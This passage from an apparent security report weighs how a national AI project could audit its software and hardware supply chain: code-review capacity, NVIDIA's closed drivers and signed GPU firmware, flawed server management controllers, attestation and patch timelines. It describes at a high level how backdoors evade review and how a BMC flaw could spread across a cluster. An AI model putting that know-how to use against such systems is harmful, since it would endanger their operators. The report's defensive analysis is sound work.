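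If about 15% of the lines change each year, as in the table, reviewers must reread 7.5 million lines a year, which takes 25 person-years of work just to keep up with the changes. The backlog formula *S* / (*r* − *c*), here with yearly figures, gives the time to finish.

| Reviewers | Lines read a year | Left over after yearly changes | Time to finish 50 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 million | None | Never |
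| 39, as at Banbury | 11.7 million | 4.2 million | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 million | 22.5 million | 2 years and 3 months |
| 200 | 60 million | 52.5 million | Just under a year |

HCSEC's 39 staff included managers and people who built test networks, so a team of that size would take even longer than 12 years. Hiring 200 reviewers at $400,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, would cost $80 million a year, which is little for a project that spends billions on chips. But HCSEC struggled to keep about 40 cleared specialists, and an AI project would need five times as many, some of whom would otherwise be building its models. AI-run audits, such as those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, are attractive mainly because they could remove this shortage of reviewers.

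### Reading less

A project can shorten the work by reading only the code its machines can run. Engineers can build a kernel without unneeded drivers, delete unused packages and record which functions run during training. Removing unused code is safer than leaving it unread, because an attacker may find a way to run code that everyone thought was unreachable. The 15 million lines in the table would take 50 person-years to read once, plus 7.5 person-years each year to keep the review current. A team the size of Banbury's could do both and finish the first reading in about a year and seven months, if all 39 were reviewers.

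Another option is to read only privileged code, such as the kernel and the system services that can control the whole machine. If that code came to 4 million lines, reading it once would take 13 person-years. Prioritizing it makes sense against an intruder trying to take over a server, but works poorly against sabotage, which needs no special privileges.

HCSEC ranked products by risk. For an AI project, the top of such a list might include programs that open files from the internet, packages with a single maintainer, and the code that calculates or combines gradients. Reviewers could sample the rest at random. Sampling gives a fair picture of a supplier's general quality, because bad habits show up throughout its code, as they did at Huawei. It is much less useful for finding a single planted flaw. If reviewers sample a tenth of the code and have a one-in-three chance of recognising the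 flaw when they read it, they have about a 3% chance of finding it.

An attacker can also use a ranking to avoid the software most likely to be audited. The person behind the xz backdoor chose a compression library whose connection to remote logins was so indirect that a ranking made before 2024 would probably have put it near the bottom.

### What reviewers miss

The figure of a third comes from a 2013 experiment in which Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. The developers found 2.33 of the flaws on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better. In 2022 Larissa Braz and colleagues found that reviewers were about eight times as likely to notice a flaw when asked to look for security problems, which is a reason to discount the ordinary reviews that open-source code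 has already had.

If each reader has a one-in-three chance of catching a given flaw, and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* readers will catch it is 1 − (2/3)^*n*. That probability is 56% for two readers and 91% for six. Six readings of the 15 million reachable lines would take 300 person-years, and six readings of the 50 million would take 1,000. Independence is a generous assumption, because a flaw that is hard for one reader to spot is usually hard for the next too.

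The security firm Trail of Bits also warns in its *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2024) that audits have a fixed time limit and that nobody should treat their findings as a comprehensive list of flaws. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read a server's memory, remained in OpenSSL for two years, until 2014, even though a second developer had reviewed the code. HCSEC reported significantly more flaws in 2019 than in 2018, but the NCSC did not think that Huawei's products had become worse. It attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and the study of some especially poor components. Many of the additional flaws had therefore probably been there all along.

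These results all concern accidental flaws or flaws that experimenters chose. A deliberate backdoor should be harder to find. Accidental flaws follow familiar patterns, such as a missing check on the length of a message, that reviewers know and tools are built to detect. An attacker can run the same tools beforehand and keep rewriting the code until they report nothing. The attacker can also split the backdoor between two components that are each harmless alone, and give it a trigger that no test will set off by chance.

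A good backdoor also looks like an accident. In November 2003 an intruder added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel's source. The lines seemed to reject an invalid combination of options, but they used one equals sign where a comparison needs two. As a result, any program that requested that combination gained administrator powers. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a typo. The developers caught it because an automatic comparison with the main repository found a change nobody had approved.

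Reading source code does sometimes expose tampering. In 2012 someone altered the software in firewalls made by Juniper, an American network company. One change replaced a constant in the random-number generator, which let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic. Such a change is hard to spot because one long string of digits looks much like another, but Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review in December 2015, about three years after it began shipping the altered software.

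Sabotage of AI training would be even harder to recognise, because the code need not break any security rule. A routine that combines gradients from thousands of chips might round some of them slightly wrong, but only at the scale of frontier runs. It would pass every check that HCSEC applied to Huawei, because it would make no improper connections or memory writes. A reviewer would have to know the correct calculation, and few people who know it are also cleared to review code full-time.

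## NVIDIA's drivers and libraries

A national AI project can compile Linux and PyTorch from source, but anything it runs on an NVIDIA GPU also depends on code that NVIDIA supplies only as compiled binaries. NVIDIA published the source code for one layer of its driver in 2022, but most of the software between PyTorch and the chip is still closed, and the firmware on the GPU needs a signature that the project cannot produce.

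### One matrix multiplication

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices. When a researcher's code multiplies two matrices in GPU memory, PyTorch usually calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for this job. cuBLAS contains many small GPU programs, tuned for different matrix sizes and chip generations, and selects one. Engineers call these programs *GPU kernels*, which are unrelated to the Linux kernel.

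PyTorch can also use the open-source compiler Triton to generate GPU kernels. Triton produces PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents. GPUs cannot run PTX directly, so NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, translates it into the chip's own instructions, which NVIDIA describes only in outline.

On either route, CUDA's *user-mode driver*, a library in the same process as PyTorch, copies the GPU kernel to the chip and adds a launch command to a queue that the chip reads. The driver's *kernel module*, the part inside Linux, sets up the queues and memory beforehand and is not involved in most individual launches. It passes much of this setup to firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU.

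| Component | Job | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Chooses a routine | Open |
| cuBLAS | Supplies a ready-made GPU kernel | Closed |
| Triton | Generates a GPU kernel instead | Open |
| ptxas | Turns Triton's output into chip instructions | Closed |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Loads the GPU kernel and queues the launch | Closed |
| Kernel module | Sets up queues and memory | Open since 2022 |
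| GSP firmware | Starts and manages the GPU | Closed and signed |

When NVIDIA released its kernel module as open source in May 2022, it said that user-mode components such as CUDA would stay closed. NVIDIA requires every part of the driver to come from the same release, so a project cannot install a newer kernel module with fixes and keep a closed library it has already examined. NVIDIA publishes the module's source as one snapshot per release, so reviewers see one large set of changes instead of a series of small, explained ones.

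### What moved into the firmware

NVIDIA moved much of the driver out of the kernel module before opening the module's source code. It introduced the GSP with its Turing chips in 2018 and gradually moved driver work there in the year before the release. The driver now runs partly on the server's main processor and partly on the GSP, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* explains. Only the part on the main processor is open. The open modules depend on the GSP, so they cannot support GPUs older than Turing, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

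The firmware starts the GPU and manages its power, among other tasks. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say what share of the old driver it contains, but the firmware is large. An early version examined by threedots.ovh was 34 megabytes. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports a talk by Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics code. Airlie said that each GPU needed two firmware files of 20 to 30 megabytes, and that many of the calls a driver makes to them were undocumented.

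NVIDIA had an ordinary engineering reason for the move. Its *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* says the GSP can access the GPU's internals with less delay than the main processor can. Publishing the kernel module's source code also helped security, because the module can control the whole server and outsiders can now read and rebuild it. But NVIDIA supports only the open modules on Grace Hopper and Blackwell, so a project using those chips cannot avoid the GSP.

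### Why the firmware cannot be replaced

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU contains a security processor that starts from read-only memory inside the chip. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver gives this processor the location of a piece of starter firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The processor checks the signature and runs the starter firmware, which checks and loads the GSP firmware. Older chips use a longer chain of checks that also starts from read-only memory, as *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the same documentation describes.

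Changing a single bit of the firmware changes its hash, and only someone with the matching private key can sign the new hash. The driver supplies the public key, so the check would be useless if the chip accepted any key. The chip presumably compares the public key with a fingerprint that NVIDIA fixed during manufacture.

A project can still inspect the firmware. The version that threedots.ovh examined was an ordinary, unencrypted RISC-V program, though NVIDIA had removed the function names, which makes it harder to read. Engineers can also delay installing new releases and check that every GPU loads the same file. But they cannot delete a suspicious function and run the rest. If they found a backdoor, they would have to persuade NVIDIA to remove it, go back to an older signed release without it, or stop using the GPUs.

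The exception is a flaw in the read-only memory itself. In 2018 researchers published one in the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch. The flaw let owners run unsigned code, and NVIDIA could not repair the consoles already sold. A state that found such a flaw in a data-centre GPU could use it to load its own firmware, but a rival that found the flaw could do the same.

Signing keys can also leak. In February 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of NVIDIA's data, including driver source code and two certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware. The gang is not publicly known to have obtained the keys for GPU firmware. Still, a state should assume that its rivals have read some NVIDIA source code that its own reviewers have not.

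### The container escape and the flaw counts

The best-known recent flaw in NVIDIA's software was in the open-source NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives programs in containers access to the GPU. The toolkit runs a setup program on the host server with administrator rights. Wiz discovered that this program accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could take over the server.

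Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later. MITRE's official record listed no known exploitation as of 18 July.

The danger was greatest for cloud companies whose customers share servers. A national project would not share its servers, but it might use containers to confine code it trusts less, such as a research tool with hundreds of dependencies. Wiz notes that the attack works even on a server without an internet connection. A poisoned container image, like the LiteLLM images of October 2026, could deliver the attack.

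Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, show that such a flaw can remain exploitable long after a fix is available. Their company, SemiAnalysis, tested 25 smaller cloud providers between April and July 2026, and a harmless version of the attack still worked on several of them. They advise providers to join an NVIDIA programme that gives advance notice of unpublished flaws. A national project would want the same notice, though every other member would also know about the flaws.

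Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also counted the flaws published each quarter in the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. They found no clear change, though they had expected a rise, at least in the three open-source programs, because AI models can now read every line of them. The counts did surge for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole, which they attribute mainly to faster changes and heavier use.

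Such counts are a poor measure of how safe the closed parts are. A low count for CUDA could mean that it has few flaws or that few outsiders have looked for them, and NVIDIA has a lot of influence over which of its flaws become public. Nanos and colleagues themselves suggest that publication may lag so far behind discovery that the count is no longer worth tracking.

### Reading and testing closed code

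A state could ask NVIDIA for access to the source code under contract. Microsoft has offered governments similar access since 2003 through its Government Security Program, which lets them read the source code of Windows and other products. More than 40 countries and international organisations have joined.

China joined the programme in its first year, but eleven years of access did not settle its doubts, and in May 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new central government computers. The ban doesn't prove that the reviews were useless, because Beijing had commercial reasons to favour Chinese software. Reviewers also need a way to match the code they read to the binaries they run, as Britain learned with Huawei.

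A vendor can also sell a rival access to its source code. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor for a Russian defence agency review the source code of ArcSight, a security product that the Pentagon used. NVIDIA does not advertise a programme that gives governments access to CUDA's source code, though its largest customers may have private arrangements. An American project that negotiated such an arrangement would want to know who else had one.

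Engineers who lack the source code can disassemble the binaries. NVIDIA's tools list the instructions in a GPU kernel, although its licence restricts reverse engineering. Analysing the disassembled code is slow, and cuBLAS runs to hundreds of megabytes. For a matrix library like this, checking the results takes less work.

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the library returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a vector *x* of random zeros and ones and compares *Cx* with *A*(*Bx*). If *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so checking with 20 random vectors leaves at most about one chance in a million of missing the error. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, while one check takes about 6*n*², or 3/*n* as many. For *n* = 8,192, all 20 checks together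 take less than 1% as many operations as the multiplication.

These figures assume exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so the checker must tolerate small differences, and a saboteur could hide errors within that tolerance. Like any test for fast16-style tampering, the check must also run on a machine whose software the saboteur does not control. Moving the matrices to that machine takes far longer than the arithmetic. A project could still check a random sample of multiplications, which would catch frequent large errors but probably miss a rare one.

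### Replacing it layer by layer

cuBLAS is the easiest part to replace. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, an open library of matrix routines with a core of about 300 lines. DeepSeek reported that it matched or beat expert-tuned libraries for most of the matrix shapes tested. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour could finish that core in an hour and a half. DeepGEMM covered far fewer cases than cuBLAS, but a frontier training run repeats a small number of matrix shapes an enormous number of times.

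In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest going further and allowing only *fused kernels*, which combine several operations in one GPU program. The project would first verify that these kernels cannot leak data, alone or in combination. They note that this would avoid the need for NVIDIA's cooperation but complicate the engineering. Their aim is to stop theft, so a defence against sabotage would also need proof that the kernels compute the right answer.

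Kernels that a project writes itself normally still pass through ptxas, NVIDIA's assembler, which could alter them if it were backdoored. Outsiders have shown that ptxas is replaceable too. Faith Ekstrand's work on an open graphics driver for NVIDIA's chips produced NAK, a compiler that generates their machine code. Corbet reports that it raised speeds from its predecessor's 20 frames a second to over 1,000. The small open-source AI framework tinygrad can run recent NVIDIA GPUs without CUDA's user-mode driver. Neither has run a frontier training job, and a project that adopted them would have to measure the loss of speed itself.

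The longest-running attempt at an independent driver is Nouveau, which began by reverse-engineering NVIDIA's hardware. In 2023 it was not ready for computing work. Its support for Hopper and Blackwell chips came two years later in *[PATCH 00/60] add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Skeggs, 2025), which a former Nouveau developer wrote after joining NVIDIA. Hubbard, also of NVIDIA, wrote separate patches to support these chips in nova-core, a newer open driver.

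Both drivers load NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware. Airlie wrote in *nouveau/gsp + kernel module firmware selection for initramfs generation* (airlied, 2023) that the Nouveau project had no input into or control over that firmware. An independent driver therefore gives a state an alternative only to the driver code it can already read.

AMD makes the main alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs and publishes much more of its software.

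| NVIDIA's part | Independent substitute | AMD's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | DeepGEMM or kernels written in Triton | Open |
| ptxas | NAK, for graphics | Open, within LLVM |
| CUDA user-mode driver | tinygrad's | Open |
| Kernel module | Nouveau, nova-core | Open, within Linux |
| GSP firmware | None without NVIDIA's keys | Closed and signed |

PyTorch runs on AMD's chips, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy enough of them to draw six gigawatts of power, so they are a serious option for a large developer. Switching to AMD would let a project rebuild almost all the software above the firmware. AMD's firmware raises the same problem as NVIDIA's. In 2023, Phoronix put the firmware for more than a decade of AMD GPUs at 80 megabytes. A project that has already bought NVIDIA's chips would also have to replace them and retune its code.

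### China's inquiry and American location checks

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It also asked NVIDIA for supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

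A proposal to put trackers in future chips is weak evidence that the H20 already had one, and the statement identified no suspicious code or circuit. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on 5 August in reply, NVIDIA's chief security officer denied that its chips contained any of these. He compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in that device. He also distinguished a hardwired kill switch from optional software that customers knowingly install.

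NVIDIA's denial is believable, since the discovery of a backdoor would severely damage its foreign sales, but customers cannot fully check the denial while the firmware is closed. The regulator doesn't seem to have published a finding. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told Chinese companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. It would require exported chips to be tracked through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In the strictest version, a GPU signals its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "potentially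 infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing.

A location check can rely on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can lengthen the delay but not shorten it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a research centre that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

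NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already uses signal delays and server data to estimate where GPUs are, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool.

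Congress may soon require more. In November it was considering three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence act. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

None of this shows that NVIDIA's chips contain a kill switch, and a chip can report its location without allowing anyone to shut it down remotely. China's concern about future chips is still reasonable, because if NVIDIA put a location check in signed firmware, the owner could not remove it, and NVIDIA could extend it in a later release.

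### Power over the vendor

The United States has far more power to inspect NVIDIA's code than China does. It is a large customer, it controls NVIDIA's export licences, and it could pass a law requiring access to the source. Government engineers could review the firmware's source and have two teams build it separately. They could then ask NVIDIA to sign the result only if the builds matched, so the government wouldn't need the signing keys. Britain never had comparable power over Huawei, whose cooperation depended on its wanting to keep selling there.

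A more lasting remedy would be a GPU that accepts firmware signed with its owner's key, as many PCs already do for operating systems, but this requires changes to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in Blackwell, whose memory protection and code checks depend on security features in the server's main processor. They also warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must approach vendors during chip design. A government that waited until its project was worth attacking would have to run it on chips designed without its requirements.

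Legal power over NVIDIA lets the government have a flaw removed once someone finds it, but does not make the code safe. A foreign agent at NVIDIA could plant a flaw before the government's reviewers saw the source code, and they would be as unlikely to find it as any other reviewers.

China can summon NVIDIA's staff and close its market to the company, but it cannot make NVIDIA hand over source code or sign altered firmware. American export rules might also forbid NVIDIA to share the technical details voluntarily. China can examine the binaries, keep the chips off outside networks, or move to Huawei's chips and software, though that move is far from complete. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents found $3.2 billion of planned and finished computing projects tied to restricted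 NVIDIA chips. The buyers included state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments.

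## Management controllers and firmware inside AI servers

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer for managing a server remotely. Its firmware can control the whole machine, while a GPU's firmware manages only one chip. Wiping the server and reinstalling Linux and every package that runs on it leaves the BMC's firmware untouched.

### A computer that stays on

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and network port, and it usually runs its own small version of Linux. Administrators can use it to restart the server, reinstall its software, check the temperature and adjust the fans. They can also see the server's screen and type as if sitting in front of it, or rewrite the firmware that starts the main processor.

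The BMC runs even when the server is off, because the power supply provides it with standby power whenever the server is plugged in. Security tools in the operating system run on the main processor and examine its memory, disks and network connections. They cannot inspect the BMC's code, which is stored and runs elsewhere. The operating system can query the BMC for its firmware version, but malicious firmware can return a false one.

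The NSA (2023) warned that attackers could use a BMC to disable a server's security features, alter data on its disks and spread malicious code across a network. A compromised BMC can corrupt a model without running any AI software, because it can restart the server with altered boot firmware, which then controls Linux and every program Linux runs.

Removing the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) would be safer but hardly practical. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Without BMCs, technicians would have to walk to each failed server.

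### Firmware in the other components

A typical data-centre server has up to 30 components with firmware that can be updated, according to Eclypsium's *Securing Your Data Center Servers at the Component Level*. Eclypsium sells firmware security tools, so it has an interest in a high count, but the number is plausible. Besides the BMC and the GPUs, they include these:

| Component | What its firmware does | What malicious firmware could do |
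|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (UEFI) | Prepares the main processor and loads Linux | Alter Linux as it loads |
| Network card | Moves data between servers, often straight to and from GPU memory | Copy or change gradients |
| Data-processing unit (DPU) | Runs network, storage and security tasks on its own processors | Let traffic past the firewall it runs |
| Disk | Finds and returns stored data | Return altered training data |
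| Power supply | Regulates voltage | Cut the power or damage the board |

The switches that connect the servers have firmware too, and often a BMC of their own.

Two defenses make some of these attacks harder. Checking training data against hashes stored elsewhere would reveal tampering, and a unit in the main processor limits which parts of memory each card can access. But large training runs depend on network cards that read and write GPU memory directly, so the unit has to let those cards access the gradients.

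### One supplier's code in many makers' servers

AMI, an American company, sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to server makers, which adapt it to their own boards. Over a dozen manufacturers depend on AMI's code, according to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. If a saboteur altered MegaRAC's source code without AMI noticing, server makers could pass the change on to customers under their own valid signatures.

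In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed an accidental flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker take control of a BMC without a password. Eclypsium found it while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023. It rated the new flaw 10.0 out of 10 in severity for a BMC connected to the internet and 9.4 for one that is not. The affected models included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs.

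An attacker could use the flaw to install malicious firmware, damage the motherboard or make the server restart endlessly. The attacker might also be able to send the same commands from one BMC to all the others on its network. Such attacks could set a project back much further than an ordinary crash, because the project couldn't use its saved weights until it had replaced thousands of ruined motherboards.

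Eclypsium did not publish the date it found the flaw, but the CVE number suggests someone had reported it by the end of 2024, at least ten weeks before AMI released a fix to server makers on 11 March 2025. According to Network World, HPE released its patch on 20 March and Lenovo released its own on 17 April. The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that both had already patched their products, so the actual delay in patching may have been shorter.

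On 25 June, 15 weeks after AMI's fix, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix or stop using the affected products, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

A flaw in shared boot firmware caused a similar problem in the autumn of 2026. AMI and most other boot firmware suppliers build on EDK II, an open-source code base. A researcher at Anthropic and another at Google found the flaw in EDK II, which lets attackers run code before the server's startup defences take effect. They had agreed to keep it secret until January 2027 so that suppliers could prepare. But AMI posted its fix publicly in September (Slashdot, *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most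 Servers On Planet Earth*, 2026), and the EDK II project had to publish a warning in October. Skilled attackers could then work out the flaw from the fix, and server makers lost about three months of preparation.

### Supermicro's repeated repairs

A signature check is supposed to stop a BMC from installing altered firmware. In January 2025 Supermicro, which makes many of the servers that AI companies use, fixed a flaw that NVIDIA's security researchers had found in its check. The flaw let someone with administrator access to a BMC install malicious firmware that the check accepted as genuine.

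The firmware security company Binarly then found a way around the fix. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes this second flaw and a related one in other Supermicro products. The related flaw also bypassed a feature meant to ensure that the BMC starts only genuine firmware. At startup, that feature checked the small program that loads the BMC's operating system but not the operating system itself, so altered code still ran.

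Supermicro tried to fix both flaws, but Binarly found ways around the fixes. A third round of fixes came out in January 2026, a year after the first. Binarly concluded in *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) that these fixes work. But Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, and on one of the boards it had put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

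A customer who installed every update promptly would have been vulnerable for that whole year. The attacker needed administrator access first, but flaws like the one in MegaRAC can provide it.

BMC firmware generally seems poorly secured. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA researchers found 18 flaws in firmware used in data centres and wrote working attacks for nine of them. A rival state could probably find such flaws too.

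### Keeping the controllers on their own network

The simplest defence is to connect the BMCs to a separate management network that only a few closely guarded computers can reach. Many organisations do not do this. In August 2026 HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented scans that found more than 86,000 BMCs open to the public internet. More than half had at least one critical flaw, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). As many as 75,000 had a flaw that researchers described in 2013. Nearly 29% of 126,761 BMCs inside company networks had a critical flaw.

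A national AI project would surely keep its BMCs off the internet, but an attacker could also exploit the MegaRAC flaw from a server's operating system, which has its own internal connection to the BMC. An attacker whose poisoned Python package gained administrator rights on one server could in principle take over that server's BMC, then use the management network to reach the rest of the cluster.

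The project can reduce this risk by turning off the internal connection where the board allows it, and by stopping BMCs from communicating with each other. The NSA recommends a virtual network, which uses the same cables and switches as other traffic but keeps the data separate. Separate cables and switches cost more, but the project then doesn't have to trust the main switches' firmware to keep the two networks apart.

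### Measured boot and attestation

A server needs a *hardware root of trust* to detect whether someone has already changed its firmware, because this can't be determined from the network. The root of trust is a component with unalterable code that starts a chain of signature checks, like the one in NVIDIA's GPUs. If a check fails, the server does not start.

*Measured boot* keeps a record of what started. Before each piece of firmware runs, the piece before it computes a hash *m* of the new code and sends it to a security chip. The chip combines *m* with the value *r* that it already holds:

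new *r* = hash(*r* followed by *m*).

Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a chosen value. If any piece changes, or the pieces run in a different order, the final value is different.

*Attestation* means reporting that value to another computer. The other computer sends a random number, and the security chip signs it together with *r*, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The other computer then compares *r* with the value approved firmware should produce, and keeps the server out of the cluster if they differ.

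Many servers have such a chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, but it normally records only what starts on the main processor. Its attestation can therefore miss malicious BMC firmware, as SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* notes. The BMC, network cards and disks each need their own root of trust.

Even complete attestation proves only that a device started with firmware on the approved list. It does not prove that the firmware is sound.

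| Problem | Does attestation detect it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker has replaced the firmware | Yes, if the measurement covers all of it |
| The device has an old version with known flaws | Yes, if the approved list excludes that version |
| Genuine firmware has an undiscovered flaw | No |
| A saboteur at the supplier added a backdoor before signing | No |
| An attacker has broken into a running BMC without changing its stored firmware | No, though a restart of the BMC would remove the intruder |

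Every server with the vulnerable MegaRAC firmware would have passed, since the firmware was exactly what AMI and the server makers had shipped.

### OpenBMC, Caliptra and outside reviews

OpenBMC is an open-source replacement for firmware such as MegaRAC. Facebook started it, and Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft helped turn it into a Linux Foundation project in 2018. A national project could read the code, remove remote-management features it does not use and compile the firmware itself. It would still need the server maker's help, because each board has its own sensors and fans and many BMCs accept only firmware the maker has signed.

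OpenBMC also has serious flaws. runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical ones that let attackers bypass OpenBMC's login and gain greater privileges. TechSpot reports that flaws from Moore's research also affected products that NVIDIA and the Chinese company H3C had derived from OpenBMC. But a project can repair open firmware without waiting for AMI and a server maker, provided the board accepts the project's signature.

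Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Caliptra checks and measures the first firmware on the chip and signs the results with a key unique to that chip. The chip's owner, as well as its maker, can sign the firmware that Caliptra itself runs. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they cannot easily confirm that a factory followed it. A project cannot add Caliptra to chips it has already bought.

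The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme, which began in 2023, checks the quality of firmware code. A device maker hires an approved security company to review its firmware, usually with access to the source. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that gives the firmware's hash and lists any unfixed flaws. A data centre can compare that hash with the one a device attests to confirm that the device runs the reviewed version. The maker pays for the review, as Huawei paid for Britain's inspection centre, and each new version needs another review. Reviewers can miss a well-hidden backdoor, but their reports give a buyer evidence about code it may never be allowed to read.

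### What NIST's draft recommends

Guo and Tomlinson published their draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. They consider firmware tampering one of the most significant threats to AI data centres. They also warn that anyone who gains full control of a server, including a customer who rents all of it, may be able to leave malicious code in its boot firmware. A project that used rented or second-hand servers would need to rewrite the firmware before using them.

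Guo and Tomlinson's main remedy is a hardware root of trust, which they call effective against firmware attacks. The Supermicro case suggests that its effectiveness depends heavily on how well the manufacturer builds it. Guo and Tomlinson set no deadlines for firmware updates and leave supply chain security to a separate effort.

The draft is voluntary for private companies, though in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) the law firm Wiley Rein expects the final version may become part of federal contracts. NIST guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so a secret government project might not have to follow them.

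### Changing the firmware on 20,000 servers

Updating the firmware on *N* servers takes *N* × *t* / *k* hours if each server is out of use for *t* hours and engineers update *k* at a time. Suppose a cluster has 20,000 servers with eight GPUs each, an update, restart and test take two hours, and engineers handle 400 servers at a time. The work then takes 100 hours, or just over four days. If one update in 200 fails, technicians must also repair 100 servers by hand. The two hours, the batch size and the failure rate are invented, but doubling the time per server would add only about four days.

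Waiting for the fix takes much longer. The first two rows below come from the MegaRAC case, and the last two are assumptions.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| AMI prepares a fix | At least 10 weeks |
| The server maker adapts it | 1 to 5 weeks |
| The project tests it on a few servers | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Engineers update the cluster and repair failures | About 1 week |
| Total | At least 14 to 20 weeks |

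After AMI releases its fix, the project would need four to ten weeks to protect the whole cluster. Attackers can start work well before that period ends. Eclypsium notes that MegaRAC's firmware files are not encrypted and that an attack is not hard to write once someone has located the flaw. If the fix proves faulty, as Supermicro's did twice, the process starts again.

A project could update every server at once and finish in an afternoon, but training would stop, and a faulty or malicious update could disable the entire cluster. During a long training run, there is pressure to wait until the run ends, which could delay the update by weeks or months.

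The BMC is also just one of 30 components in each server that need firmware updates, so the cluster has 600,000 copies of firmware. If suppliers released two updates a year for each type of component, engineers would have to test and install 60 a year, more than one a week. Most projects would combine them into a few large updates a year, but fix flaws sooner if attackers were already exploiting them.

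## Compilers that hide a backdoor, and how to test for one

A project that builds its software from source still has to trust its compilers, because a tampered compiler can add a backdoor that does not appear in any source file. Reading the compiler's own source code cannot rule this out, because the earlier compiler that compiled it may also have been tampered with.

### Thompson's argument

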